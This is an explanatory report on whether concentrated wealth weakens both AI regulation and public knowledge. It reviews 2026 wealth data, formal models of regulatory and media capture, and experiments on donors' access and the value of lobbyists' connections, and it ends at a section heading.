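# Concentrated Wealth as a Common Cause of Weak AI Regulation and Declining Public Knowledge

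## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Wealth concentration is the share of all privately owned assets that a small group holds, such as the richest 0.1% of households. In the United States it is higher than at any time since the central bank's records began in 1989. Some economists, technologists and writers on AI safety argue that this concentration weakens society's control of artificial intelligence by making governments less able to write and enforce rules for AI companies, and the public less able to find out what is true about AI. If they are right, better laws and a better-informed public are less able to make up for each other's failures than people suppose, because concentrated wealth weakens both.

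### The claim as a diagram

A common cause is a factor that produces two outcomes, so that they tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. A hard frost bursts pipes and also delays trains. To draw the claim about AI, write "wealth concentration" at the top of a page, with "weak AI regulation" and "epistemic decline" (roughly, a public that knows less than it did) side by side below it. Then add these arrows:

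- wealth concentration → weak AI regulation, through lobbying, campaign money and lawsuits
- wealth concentration → epistemic decline, through ownership of news outlets and platforms, and through funding of research
- epistemic decline → weak AI regulation, because a misinformed public demands less of it
- weak AI regulation → wealth concentration, because lightly regulated companies make their owners richer
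- AI → wealth concentration, because the technology itself creates fortunes

The top two arrows are the claim proper. Some algebra shows why the link from public knowledge to regulation matters as well. Let W stand for wealth concentration, K for public knowledge and R for the strength of regulation, and suppose that effects simply add up:

K = −bW + other causes

R = −aW + cK + other causes

Substituting the top equation into the bottom one shows that a one-unit rise in W lowers R by a + bc. The term a is the direct damage to regulation, and bc is the damage that passes through the public. If b is zero, wealth is not a common cause, whatever it does to regulation. If a is zero, a good enough information campaign could undo all the harm. If both are positive, the campaign helps but leaves the direct damage in place.

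The sign of c is less obvious than most versions of the claim assume. A worse-informed public might underrate AI's dangers and ask for too little regulation, but it might also overrate them and ask for a great deal, which would make the law stricter.

The possible effect of regulation on wealth creates a different difficulty. Rich people may have weakened the rules, or weak rules may have made people rich, and data from a single year would look the same either way. The common cause could also be something other than wealth. Party polarisation, for example, could block legislation and lead people to distrust accurate news, with wealth playing no part.

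### Who argues it, and who doubts it

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) imagines AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were highly progressive and antitrust policy was strong. He thinks the country would very likely have contained the damage. AI has instead arrived in an economy where a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence, and he expects this to magnify the harm. He also calls concentrated wealth both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement.

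In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go further, calling the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Their essay includes both main causal links. It argues that companies and their owners use money to enact an agenda against the popular will, and that they also set the terms of public debate, steering it towards superintelligence and away from who profits. Its evidence is a set of recent episodes, mostly local planning fights and election spending. A follow-up the next month, Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), proposes taxation, antitrust enforcement and wider duties for corporations, none of them specific to AI. These remedies fit a causal diagram in which the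 problems start with concentrated wealth rather than with AI.

On the forums where AI safety researchers debate, a few writers rank concentrated power above misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. They argue mainly that concentration needs fewer things to go wrong. It can happen with perfectly obedient AI, which may even speed it up by serving whoever owns it. Others argue that public understanding and public institutions were already declining before AI arrived, so forecasts that start from healthy institutions begin with a false assumption. These posts are arguments and home-made simulations, and the writers mostly present them as such. The preprint *The Great Compression* (2026) goes further than any of the posts, combining twenty years of democratic decline with AI-driven concentration and warning of a stable "neo-feudal" order under a tiny class of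 infrastructure owners.

One reason to doubt the claim is that rich companies do not all want the same thing. In a New York congressional primary in 2026, political committees linked to the rival AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. Schneier and Sanders reply that the two companies are fundamentally on the same side, because both profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful. They may be right, but a company can profit from a belief that is true, and money spent on both sides may partly cancel out.

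Another objection is that the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984, when both were very powerful. The forum writers answer that workers could still strike then, whereas workers replaced by AI could not. Their answer depends on AI replacing far more workers than it has so far. Krugman also accepts that AI's effects might provoke a pushback against oligarchy.

In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), University of Chicago economist Eric Zwick said the widening wealth gap at the very top looked more like a product of current economic shocks than a deep structural change. He was not speaking about politics, but if the gap is temporary, a theory that treats concentrated wealth as a lasting condition is somewhat weaker.

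### How concentrated wealth is now

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes the main US series, which gives quarterly estimates of household wealth since the third quarter of 1989 for five groups, from the top 0.1% to the bottom half. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% held 32.5% of the total, the highest share in the series, as Beren (2026) reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The bottom half held 2.3%, down from a peak of 4.1% in 1992. The top 0.1%, or 136,779 households, held 15%, which is nearly $28 trillion, or about $204 million per household. Osmonbekov found that this group's wealth had more than doubled since the end of 2019.

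Most of this came from stocks. More than half of the top 0.1%'s assets are stocks and mutual funds, and the stock market has repeatedly hit record highs, largely because of AI and technology companies. Zwick pointed out that the Fed's data cannot show whether the very richest own more AI stocks than other rich people, because the method assumes that every group holds the same mix. The data also cover whoever is in the top group each quarter rather than following the same families over time.

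Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) noted that wealth inequality levelled off for several years in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose with three years of stock market gains. Anyone who blames concentrated wealth for a decline in public knowledge during the flat years therefore has to argue that the effect is delayed, or that it depends on the level of inequality rather than on changes in it. Either could be true, but both arguments make the claim harder to refute.

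The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. This group's share of global wealth rose from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*.

AI has quickly created some very large fortunes. Six co-founders of Anthropic appeared on Forbes's 2026 list of the 400 richest Americans, published in September, with about $15.5 billion each, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic六创始人登福布斯400富豪榜，人均约155亿美元* (2026). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, entered the list at $25.5 billion and that 14 other AI founders also made the list.

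The 400 richest Americans were together worth $8 trillion, up $1.4 trillion in a year, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). Brockman and the six from Anthropic account for only about 1.5% of that. AI probably affects top fortunes more through the share prices of big technology companies. According to a broader tally in Skai.gr's *Η AI απογειώνει τις περιουσίες των δισεκατομμυριούχων* (2026), the AI boom added $845 billion to billionaires' fortunes in nine months, although nobody can cleanly separate AI's effect on a share price from other influences.

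Such fortunes also fluctuate sharply. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's wealth passed $1.3 trillion after the rocket and AI company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, then fell to $957 billion by June 24. A political theory that depends on a steady amount of wealth at the top has to account for a gain and loss of about a third of a trillion dollars within two weeks.

### Four quantities that people confuse

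Wealth concentration is easy to confuse with three other things, and evidence about any of them is not necessarily evidence about wealth. Schneier and Sanders, for example, write of "trillion-dollar AI companies and their trillionaire oligarchs", as though one implied the other.

Income inequality measures differences in what people earn in a year. Worldwide, the richest tenth own 75% of wealth, while the top tenth of earners take a little over half of income. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) puts the top tenth's share in India at 65% of wealth and about 58% of income. India is therefore more unequal than the world as a whole by income but less unequal by wealth. A researcher testing whether inequality correlates with weak regulation could rank places in opposite orders depending on which measure they used. The difference also matters for the mechanism,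 because a newspaper or television network usually costs more than anyone earns in a year.

Market concentration is the share of an industry's sales, users or computing power that its largest firms hold. When the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, the market became less concentrated, but John D. Rockefeller lost no wealth because he owned the same fraction of each successor company as he had of the original. A successful antitrust case against an AI company could likewise reduce market concentration without reducing its owners' wealth.

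Company size is also distinct from personal wealth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, and Forbes credits each of its six co-founders with about 1.6% of the company. Bloomberg's *Musk's Fortune Soars Above $600 Billion on New SpaceX Valuation* (2025) reports that SpaceX was worth about $800 billion in December 2025 and Musk's 42% stake was worth $317 billion. Musk's stake was therefore worth about twenty times as much as each Anthropic co-founder's, although the companies were of similar size. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, owns no direct stake in it, and his $3.3 billion fortune was too small for the Forbes list.

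Most records of political spending on AI concern companies, and a company with a million small shareholders can lobby as hard as one with a single owner. Proof that AI companies sway lawmakers would therefore support a theory of corporate power, but to support the common-cause claim about concentrated wealth, someone would also have to show that it matters who owns those companies.

### Capture, capacity and epistemic decline

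Regulatory capture means steering rules or their enforcement toward a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. An industry may get rules weakened, or its leading firms may get rules shaped to keep rivals out, for example through a mandatory test that only they can afford. Schneier and Sanders see both forms in the rival election committees. In their account, OpenAI's affiliates want slow-moving federal lawmakers in charge instead of state regulators, while Anthropic wants a heavier regulatory framework that suits its image as the compliance-minded vendor.

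A two-way definition can make any company look like a captor, whether it opposes a rule or supports it. To keep the term useful, the definition must also consider what the rule does. A large company's support for a costly test does not make the test capture if it catches dangerous systems, but it probably is capture if it catches nothing and small firms close.

An industry can also capture regulators by controlling the evidence and expertise they rely on, which is called information capture. Media capture affects the public in a similar way, when owners, advertisers or governments with a stake in a story control what news outlets report.

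A regulator that nobody has captured can still fail if it lacks regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal power and independence a government needs to make and enforce rules. In Saline township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, officials voted to reject a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle were backing. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Nobody had steered the officials, since they voted against the project, but they seem to have lacked the means to hold out against a much richer opponent in court. Rules about conflicts of interest would not have given them those means.

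Epistemic decline is a measurable fall in how well informed the public is, how accurate its beliefs are, or how well it can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Surveys can track each of these, and one can fall without the others. For example, a person may know fewer facts than before and still judge sources well. Few people knew anything about advanced AI ten years ago, so ignorance about it today may be long-standing rather than a sign of decline. Public disagreement with experts about what to do does not by itself count as decline either.

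### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method can test the whole causal diagram. Formal models can show whether a chain of incentives is coherent and under what conditions money would buy policy, but not how large the effect is in a real legislature. Experiments can isolate one causal link by randomly assigning people to, say, different news sources, though only for the people and weeks studied. Natural experiments, in which a real event changes one factor in some places and not others for unrelated reasons, are closer to ordinary politics, but that factor is usually something related to wealth concentration, such as a campaign finance ruling or a newspaper's new owner, and hardly ever wealth concentration itself. Cross-country statistics do measure wealth concentration, but there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and cause can run in either direction. Disclosure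 records show who spent how much on whom, but not whether the money changed a vote or went to politicians who already agreed. Surveys show what people believe but seldom why. Case histories are the best place to see money fail, because a historian can follow a bill that passed over heavy opposition, but people tend to write up the dramatic cases. The strongest evidence would be a large change in top wealth shares that had nothing to do with politics, followed by changes in both regulation and public knowledge. If only one of them changed, wealth might still be a serious problem for AI policy, but it would not be a common cause.

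## Formal models of how wealth buys policy and news coverage

Governments often grant favours to industries, even though most voters lose a little from each one and together could vote out whoever granted it. The oldest models in this field try to explain why, starting from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. When a group wins something from the government, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Economists call this free riding. The problem is worse in a large group, where one person's effort hardly changes the outcome.

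### Small groups with large stakes

The economist George Stigler adopted Olson's conclusion that a small group of producers would organise more successfully than a large, scattered group of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used the example of American limits on oil imports, which he thought cost the country $5 billion or more a year, about $25 per American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners who held the import quotas had an enormous amount at stake.

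Elections do little to correct this, because people vote rarely and on many issues at once. If a legislator refuses subsidies to ten industries, all ten will work to elect someone more willing to grant them, while the voters who saved a few dollars from each refusal will probably never hear about it. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it.

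Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. In the early 1930s, American states set weight limits on trucks, which were starting to take business from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for, and where the roads were better. These factors explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he tried to predict when states would start licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A critic in ProMarket cites his most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, as the prime example of his overclaiming.

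Stigler was also writing about industries, not rich people. He guessed that a more concentrated industry could put more resources into a campaign for legislation, but he meant market concentration, not concentrated wealth. The largest firms did not always gain the most. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more political influence than their output would suggest.

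Stigler's argument can be extended to wealth concentration, because a single owner has more reason to lobby than many small owners do. If a thousand people each own a thousandth of something, each receives a thousandth of what a lobbying campaign brings in and would rather somebody else paid for it, whereas a single owner receives everything and needs nobody's cooperation. But a company can lobby on behalf of any number of shareholders, so concentrated personal wealth probably matters most for causes that no single company has much reason to fund, such as lower inheritance taxes.

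### Why regulators still need votes

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's account into equations and found a limit to how much an industry can win. Imagine a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who benefit from a rule. A beneficiary supports the regulator with probability f, which rises with the benefit per person. A loser opposes the regulator with probability h, which rises with the cost per person and falls when the beneficiaries spend money to calm the opposition.

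Suppose a regulator has raised a price to the level that gives the industry the most profit. A small cut would then cost the industry almost nothing, because profits are flat near their peak, but it would please some customers, so a regulator who wants votes will always make it. Peltzman concluded that even when one industry gets all the benefits of regulation, it gets less than a perfect agent would have won for it. A regulator can also gain by treating people on the same side differently, subsidising some consumers and taxing some producers, so no single interest wins everything. Peltzman reported that Stigler had also reached this conclusion.

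This makes capture harder to detect. Companies may have influenced an AI safety law even if they dislike it, since Peltzman's regulator would give the public something even in a thoroughly captured system. How much the public gets depends on h, and people who do not know what a rule costs them are unlikely to oppose it. The model therefore gives a reason to expect public knowledge to affect regulation.

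### Paying a newspaper to mislead voters

Stigler's and Peltzman's voters know little because learning is expensive. Petrova (2007), in *Inequality and Media Capture*, a draft of an article published in 2008, asked when the rich would pay to make voters believe something false. In this model the population has a rich minority and a poorer majority. Everyone pays the same tax rate t, and the government spends the revenue on a public good, such as roads or schools. A person's wellbeing is

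U = W(1 − t) + √G

where W is now that person's income (not wealth concentration, as in the earlier equations) and G is the amount of the public good. The square root means that each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before. If Y is the society's total income and z is the productivity of public spending, then G = z × t × Y.

Calculus gives the tax rate that each person would choose:

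preferred t = zY / 4W²

Everyone wants a higher tax when public spending is productive. People with low incomes want a higher tax than the rich do, because they get the same roads and schools for less money. They are the majority, so they decide the rate.

The rich know whether z is high or low, but most other people rely on a newspaper to find out. When z is high, the rich want voters to think it is low, since voters would then choose a lower tax. They can offer the newspaper money to misreport z. Misreporting harms the newspaper through lost readers, a damaged reputation or journalists' guilt, and the size of this harm varies unpredictably. The newspaper takes the money if the offer outweighs the harm.

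Voters in Petrova's model know that the newspaper may have been paid to publish a false report. If it reports that public spending is productive, they believe it, because nobody would pay for that lie. If it reports that spending is unproductive, they lower their preferred tax, but by less than they would if they were sure the report was true. In equilibrium, they correctly judge how often such reports are false.

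Written compactly, the most the rich will pay is

maximum payment = α × λ × (1 − q) × gain

where α is the rich share of the population and "gain" is what each rich person gets from the lower tax. The chance that the median voter, whose vote decides the election, has an independent source of information is q. Petrova's basic version leaves out λ, the chance that the median voter's wishes determine policy at all, and adds it later to represent how democratic the country is.

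### A worked example

Suppose a society has an average income of 1, and a tenth of its people are rich. The productivity of public spending could be 1 or 1.5, and is in fact 1.5. Voters trust the newspaper completely and have no other source of information, and the median voter always decides. The table compares two ways of dividing the same total income.

| | Rich earn 2.8, others 0.8 | Rich earn 3.7, others 0.7 |
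|---|---|---|
| Tax if the newspaper tells the truth | 59% | 77% |
| Tax if the newspaper lies | 39% | 51% |
| Gain to each rich person from the lie | 0.375 | 0.747 |
| Loss to each other person from the lie | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Most that the rich together would pay | 0.037 | 0.075 |

The tax rates are unrealistically high, but the comparison is informative. When the incomes of the rich rise by about a third and everyone else's fall by an eighth, the amount the rich would pay for the lie doubles, because the majority wants a higher tax and each percentage point costs a rich person more.

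If there is an even chance that the median voter has an independent source, both figures halve, to about 0.019 and 0.037. The figure for the more unequal society is then about the same as the original figure for the more equal one, so better access to independent news can offset a large rise in inequality. Voter suspicion also reduces what the rich would pay. If voters think that half of all unfavourable reports are false, the tax in the more equal society falls only to 48%, and the most the rich would pay drops to about 0.020.

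The example also fits the pattern that Stigler described. Each rich person gains more than twenty times as much as each other person loses, so the rich have a far stronger reason to act. Ignoring the cost of the lie to the newspaper, the rich also gain more in total than everyone else loses, because the majority pays so little per person that it votes for more of the public good than would maximise total wellbeing. With other numbers, the lie could reduce total wellbeing. Showing that the rich distort the news therefore does not prove that society as a whole is worse off, although people may object to the deception or to who pays for it.

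### Evidence from two inheritance taxes

Petrova illustrates the model with the campaign against the American estate tax, which only the richest 1–2% of people paid. According to estimates cited in the paper, 18 very rich families had spent $490.3 million fighting it since 1998, mostly on media campaigns, and they stood to save up to $71.6 billion. Surveys found that half of Americans believed most families had to pay the tax, and a third thought they would pay it themselves. In 2001 Congress voted for a temporary repeal. The episode fits the model, but it does not show that the campaign caused the mistaken beliefs, which may have been common already.

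The families spent less than a hundredth of what they hoped to save. The model would also predict this, because the rich pay only what it costs to persuade the newspaper, however much the lie is worth to them. Where persuasion is cheap, the rich could have a lot of influence even if records show little spending.

Russia abolished its inheritance tax in 2005, after President Putin proposed doing so in his annual address. Petrova searched more than 100 Russian newspapers and found only three articles that discussed the tax's possible benefits and drawbacks. The public had no say in the decision, so nobody needed to persuade it. In the formula, misleading voters is a poor investment when λ is low. This fits Petrova's country statistics, examined in a later section, which show a stronger link between inequality and restricted media in democracies.

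This complicates the claim that wealth is a common cause. If rich people can get the rules they want directly from officials, they have less reason to pay for misleading news, so wealth may weaken regulation while doing little to public knowledge. Wealth is likely to damage both only where voters have enough power to make misleading them worthwhile.

The model also concerns incomes rather than wealth, and it assumes that the rich split the cost equally, with no free riding. A tenth of the American population is more than 30 million people, who could not easily act together as eighteen families could. Concentration at the very top may therefore matter more than the model implies. On the other hand, nearly all rich people gain from lower taxes, but only some gain from weak AI rules.

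### Who owns the newspaper

*Media Capture and Wealth Concentration*, by the economist Giacomo Corneo, gives ownership a more direct role. It considers a vote on a project that raises productivity but harms the public, such as a profitable factory that pollutes. Voters learn about the harm from the media, which may secretly collude with interest groups.

The way a company's ownership is distributed affects who wants its harmful projects. Suppose a project adds $100,000 to a company's profits and does $200,000 of damage, spread evenly over a town of 1,000 people. If everyone in town owns an equal share of the company, each person gains $100 and loses $200, so nobody wants the project. If one resident owns half of the company, the project and its damage are the same, but that resident gains $50,000 and loses $200, and would pay a great deal for news coverage that plays down the damage. A profitable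 but dangerous AI system would be such a project.

Corneo writes in the abstract that media bias becomes more likely as financial wealth becomes more concentrated. A later version, *Media Capture in a Democracy* (2005), refers instead to the concentration of firm ownership. The two usually go together, but a billionaire could hold a small stake in every company. That billionaire would suffer some of the damage that one company does to the others, and so might oppose the project. Corneo also found that biased news can leave people better off, though only under restrictive conditions.

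The Seattle Times looks like a case of an owner's interest affecting the news. Petrova notes that its controlling owner, Frank Blethen, strongly opposed the estate tax, and that the newspaper campaigned against the tax for years although it was rather liberal on most other issues. But Petrova also cites work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro suggesting that, at least in the United States, media owners and their audiences have no significant conflict of interest, in which case examples like this may be exceptions.

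Concentrated ownership can also protect a newspaper from political influence. *Corporate Governance and Public Corruption*, a World Bank working paper (Cusolito 2010), models a corrupt politician who tries to pay a newspaper's controlling shareholder to suppress a story. Publishing the story would bring in readers and profit. A shareholder who owns 80% of the company would lose 80% of that profit by suppressing it, so the bribe must be large. In Bosnia, the sole owner of the main newspaper, Dnevni Avaz, broke with the ruling party in 2000, and party officials tried but failed to force him to support it again.

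If nobody has a majority, the large shareholders compete for control by promising to compensate the small ones when the newspaper has no story to sell. The larger the largest stake, the less compensation its owner has to promise and the cheaper the bribe. Cusolito concludes that an intermediate level of concentration is worst. Her data on 28 countries only slightly support this. When no shareholder has a majority, the two estimated effects of a larger largest stake on corruption nearly cancel out, at −0.181 and +0.191 standard deviations.

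Cusolito's result is compatible with Corneo's. A large stake in a newspaper makes the owner expensive for an outsider to bribe, but it doesn't protect coverage when the owner wants a story suppressed, as might happen if a major investor in AI companies bought a newspaper.

### How many newspapers there are

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat 2005; final version 2006) examines how competition between outlets affects media capture. In the model, the government pays the media to hide evidence that it is bad, and the media can suppress evidence but not invent it.

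Suppose that five newspapers have a scoop worth $10 million in extra revenue, which they would split equally if they all published. To silence them, the government has to pay each one $10 million rather than its $2 million share, because a newspaper could earn the full $10 million by publishing alone while the other four kept quiet. Silencing all five would therefore cost $50 million. If staying in power is worth $45 million to the government, it could afford to suppress the scoop if four newspapers had it, but not if five did.

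The price also depends on how easily the government can pass benefits to owners. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and its car business could gain from road building or limits on Asian imports. An owner with no other businesses is harder to reward. In Peru, where an aide to President Alberto Fujimori recorded the bribes he paid, the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did.

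The same arithmetic should apply if the buyer is a rich person, except that a rich person can buy the outlet instead of paying it again for each new scandal, as a government usually has to.

*The Political Economy of Mass Media* (Prat and Strömberg, 2011) surveys the research and judges plural ownership to be the most effective defence against media capture. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) shows that this defence can fail when two assumptions in Besley and Prat's model are changed. The first is that one honest newspaper informs everybody. If many people do not follow politics, a politician can leave a few small outlets alone and still win. The second change is to let competition cut profits, which makes a struggling outlet need the politician's money more. If profits fall fast enough as readership shrinks, the total cost of silencing the press can approach zero as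 the number of outlets grows. The paper cites research in which the arrival of a new newspaper cut existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenue by 38–43%.

Both results may be right, but in different markets. A city with five profitable newspapers fits Besley and Prat's model, while a market with hundreds of struggling websites is closer to the one Trombetta and Rossignoli describe.

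AI may also make it cheaper to influence people directly, without a news outlet. *Polarization by Design* (2025) describes a ruling elite that needs enough public support to carry out a policy and can use AI to spread targeted information or misinformation more efficiently. In Petrova's model, cheaper persuasion would make capture more common at any level of inequality, although suspicious voters would believe less of what they read.

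### When few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business power depends heavily on an issue's salience, or how much attention the public pays to it. He studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, a technical subject that few voters follow. On such issues, legislators rely on managers for expertise and leave the details to committees and working groups where managers are well represented. Business usually gets its way through this process, which Culpepper calls "quiet politics". When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by defying business, and technical expertise counts for less.

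This fits Peltzman's model, since attentive people are more likely to punish a regulator who harms them. It also lets the media reduce the influence of organised groups without changing anyone's opinion. Dyck and colleagues, quoted in *Superstars in politics* (2014), describe the media as a partial counterweight to small but well-organised groups, because news mixed with entertainment reaches voters who would not seek out information about policy.

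But the public does not always focus on the policy. Junichiro Koizumi was a charismatic Japanese prime minister whose programme interest groups fiercely opposed. *Superstars in politics* examines whether voters supported his proposals or just liked him. A popular leader can defeat a lobby without the public learning much about the issue, so regulation could become stronger while public knowledge stayed the same.

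Salience also makes it risky to judge influence by comparing spending with results. A company that can get its way quietly doesn't need an expensive campaign, so it may spend the most on prominent fights it is losing. A researcher who studied only those fights would conclude that spending rarely buys influence.

### Predictions that data can test

If Petrova is right, rising inequality in a democracy should distort the news more, and the effect should be weaker where more people have independent sources or where voters have little power. The ideal test would compare what outlets report with what is true. Petrova instead uses expert ratings of press freedom. These reflect pressure from governments as well as from the rich, so a country could score badly for reasons that have little to do with wealth.

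Corneo's model implies that an outlet's coverage should be most slanted on subjects in which its owner has a large financial stake, and that the slant should change when the outlet or the stake changes hands. If a newspaper's new owner had investments in AI, for example, the paper's AI coverage should shift more than its coverage of crime or sport. A similar shift across all subjects would suggest that the cause was the owner's political views or new ideas about the market.

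In Besley and Prat's model, a new outlet makes media capture harder, but in Trombetta and Rossignoli's it makes capture easier in some crowded, unprofitable markets. A test of the two models therefore needs data on profits as well as on the number of outlets.

In regulation, Stigler and Culpepper would expect money to achieve most on obscure questions with no organised opposition, such as the wording of a technical standard. Organised opponents do seem to matter. Stigler found that states with more livestock licensed vets later, and livestock farmers were easily organised customers who would have had to pay higher fees. If companies won just as often on prominent issues with strong opponents, these accounts would be wrong about how money works, and money would be more powerful than they suggest.

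*Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) shows why rich interests on opposite sides may cancel out each other's influence on policy but still leave people knowing less than they would with an honest press. In the model, two groups with opposite aims secretly try to control news stories. A group that succeeds can publish whatever it likes, and readers cannot tell which stories are honest. Both groups publish strongly worded stories that favour their own side, so readers learn to distrust strong claims in either direction, including true ones. As a result, opinion may not move much towards either side.

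Competition between the left and right also leaves each side dominating different outlets rather than making each outlet balanced. If readers expect the left to control a newspaper, they discount its left-wing stories, so the right gains less by fighting for control of it. Readers mostly choose outlets that lean their own way.

These results depend on secrecy. In other models, people can learn more from rivals with opposed interests when they know who is speaking or can verify the evidence. The 2026 fight between AI donors in New York could therefore have informed voters if they knew who was paying for each message, but mainly made them more cynical if they did not. To test this, researchers would need to measure what voters knew about AI before and after such a campaign, and record who won.

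## Experiments and natural experiments on money and policy

A favourable vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation changed the vote, since companies may give to politicians who already agree with them. Conversely, if companies spend most on legislators whose votes are uncertain and nothing on safe allies, donations could appear to have no effect even when they work. Researchers therefore look for cases in which chance, or something close to it, decides which politicians a company has given money to or is connected to.

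### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, it found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and would attend a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned the meeting requests into an experiment. They sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records and randomly picked one from each group. The email to that office described the visitors as local campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them as local constituents.

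| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting but a large effect on who attended. Gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The exact size of the effect is much less certain because the second row compares eight offices with three.

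The emails never said that the visitors had given to the representative being contacted. The offices may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors were better informed or cared more about the issue. Kalla and Broockman could not tell which, and the difference matters for reform because public funding of campaigns would remove the hope of donations but not the assumption that donors know more. They also learned little about the effect on policy. Only nine representatives sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

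Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five American states complied with freedom of information requests in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This is compatible with donors having greater access to members of Congress, because officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can turn down any meeting.

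### What clients pay lobbyists for

Between 1998 and 2008, people who had worked for the federal government brought in 56% of the revenue of American lobbying firms. Clients might have hired them for their expertise or their connections, and a job in Congress provides both. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by following former congressional aides whose old boss left office. These aides lost their connection to a serving politician but kept any knowledge of health policy or Senate procedure.

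In simplified form, their model for each six-month period is

log revenue = lobbyist's usual level + β × former bosses still in office + period effect + other influences

Because the period effect differs by party and chamber, the model compares, for example, a lobbyist who once worked for a departing Republican senator with lobbyists whose Republican senators stayed. The estimate of β for senators implies a 24% fall in revenue when the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, but it dropped in the half-year after the senator left and was still about 20% lower three years later. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found the drop in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected.

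The loss depended on the politician's power. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for those whose senator sat on Appropriations, which controls spending. In the House, the average effect was small and statistically insignificant, but lobbyists tied to a member of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35%. If a senator or representative sat on none of the main budget committees, the departure had no detectable effect.

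Only 88 lobbyists in the data lost their connection to a senator, and the $182,000 is business lost by everyone on a lobbyist's contracts, not a cut in that lobbyist's pay. A bigger limitation is that the study measures what clients paid for connections without showing that they got anything in return. Companies with a lot at stake would probably not keep paying for a decade if they got nothing, but businesses do sometimes overpay for famous names.

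*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) used records of about 37,000 lobbyists to compare connections with expertise. It counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year was on the same issue. When politicians moved to new committees, their connected lobbyists tended to follow them to the new issues, which lobbyists selling only expertise would have had no reason to do. For example, a health lobbyist whose contact moved to a defence committee became more likely to take on defence work. Depending on the model, connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians shared between 17% and 77% more new issues than the average pair.

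Expertise also mattered. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. This fits the idea that politicians want information, since advocates with opposite biases have trouble exaggerating in front of each other. But clients paid 8–10% more for work that involved a relevant connection and only 3–5% more when it involved a relevant specialist. When an issue became busy in Congress, more non-specialists began to lobby on it, and specialists in it did not earn a larger premium.

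The price comparison is weaker evidence than the test of who follows whom, because clients with more at stake may hire connected lobbyists and also pay more for everything. Donations are also a rough measure of connection, since only 38.6% of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress had donated to that relative. Still, Bertrand and colleagues found few people with technical training at large lobbying firms, even on subjects such as biotechnology and nuclear energy, so AI companies may not need lobbyists who understand AI.

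### Gifts to charity

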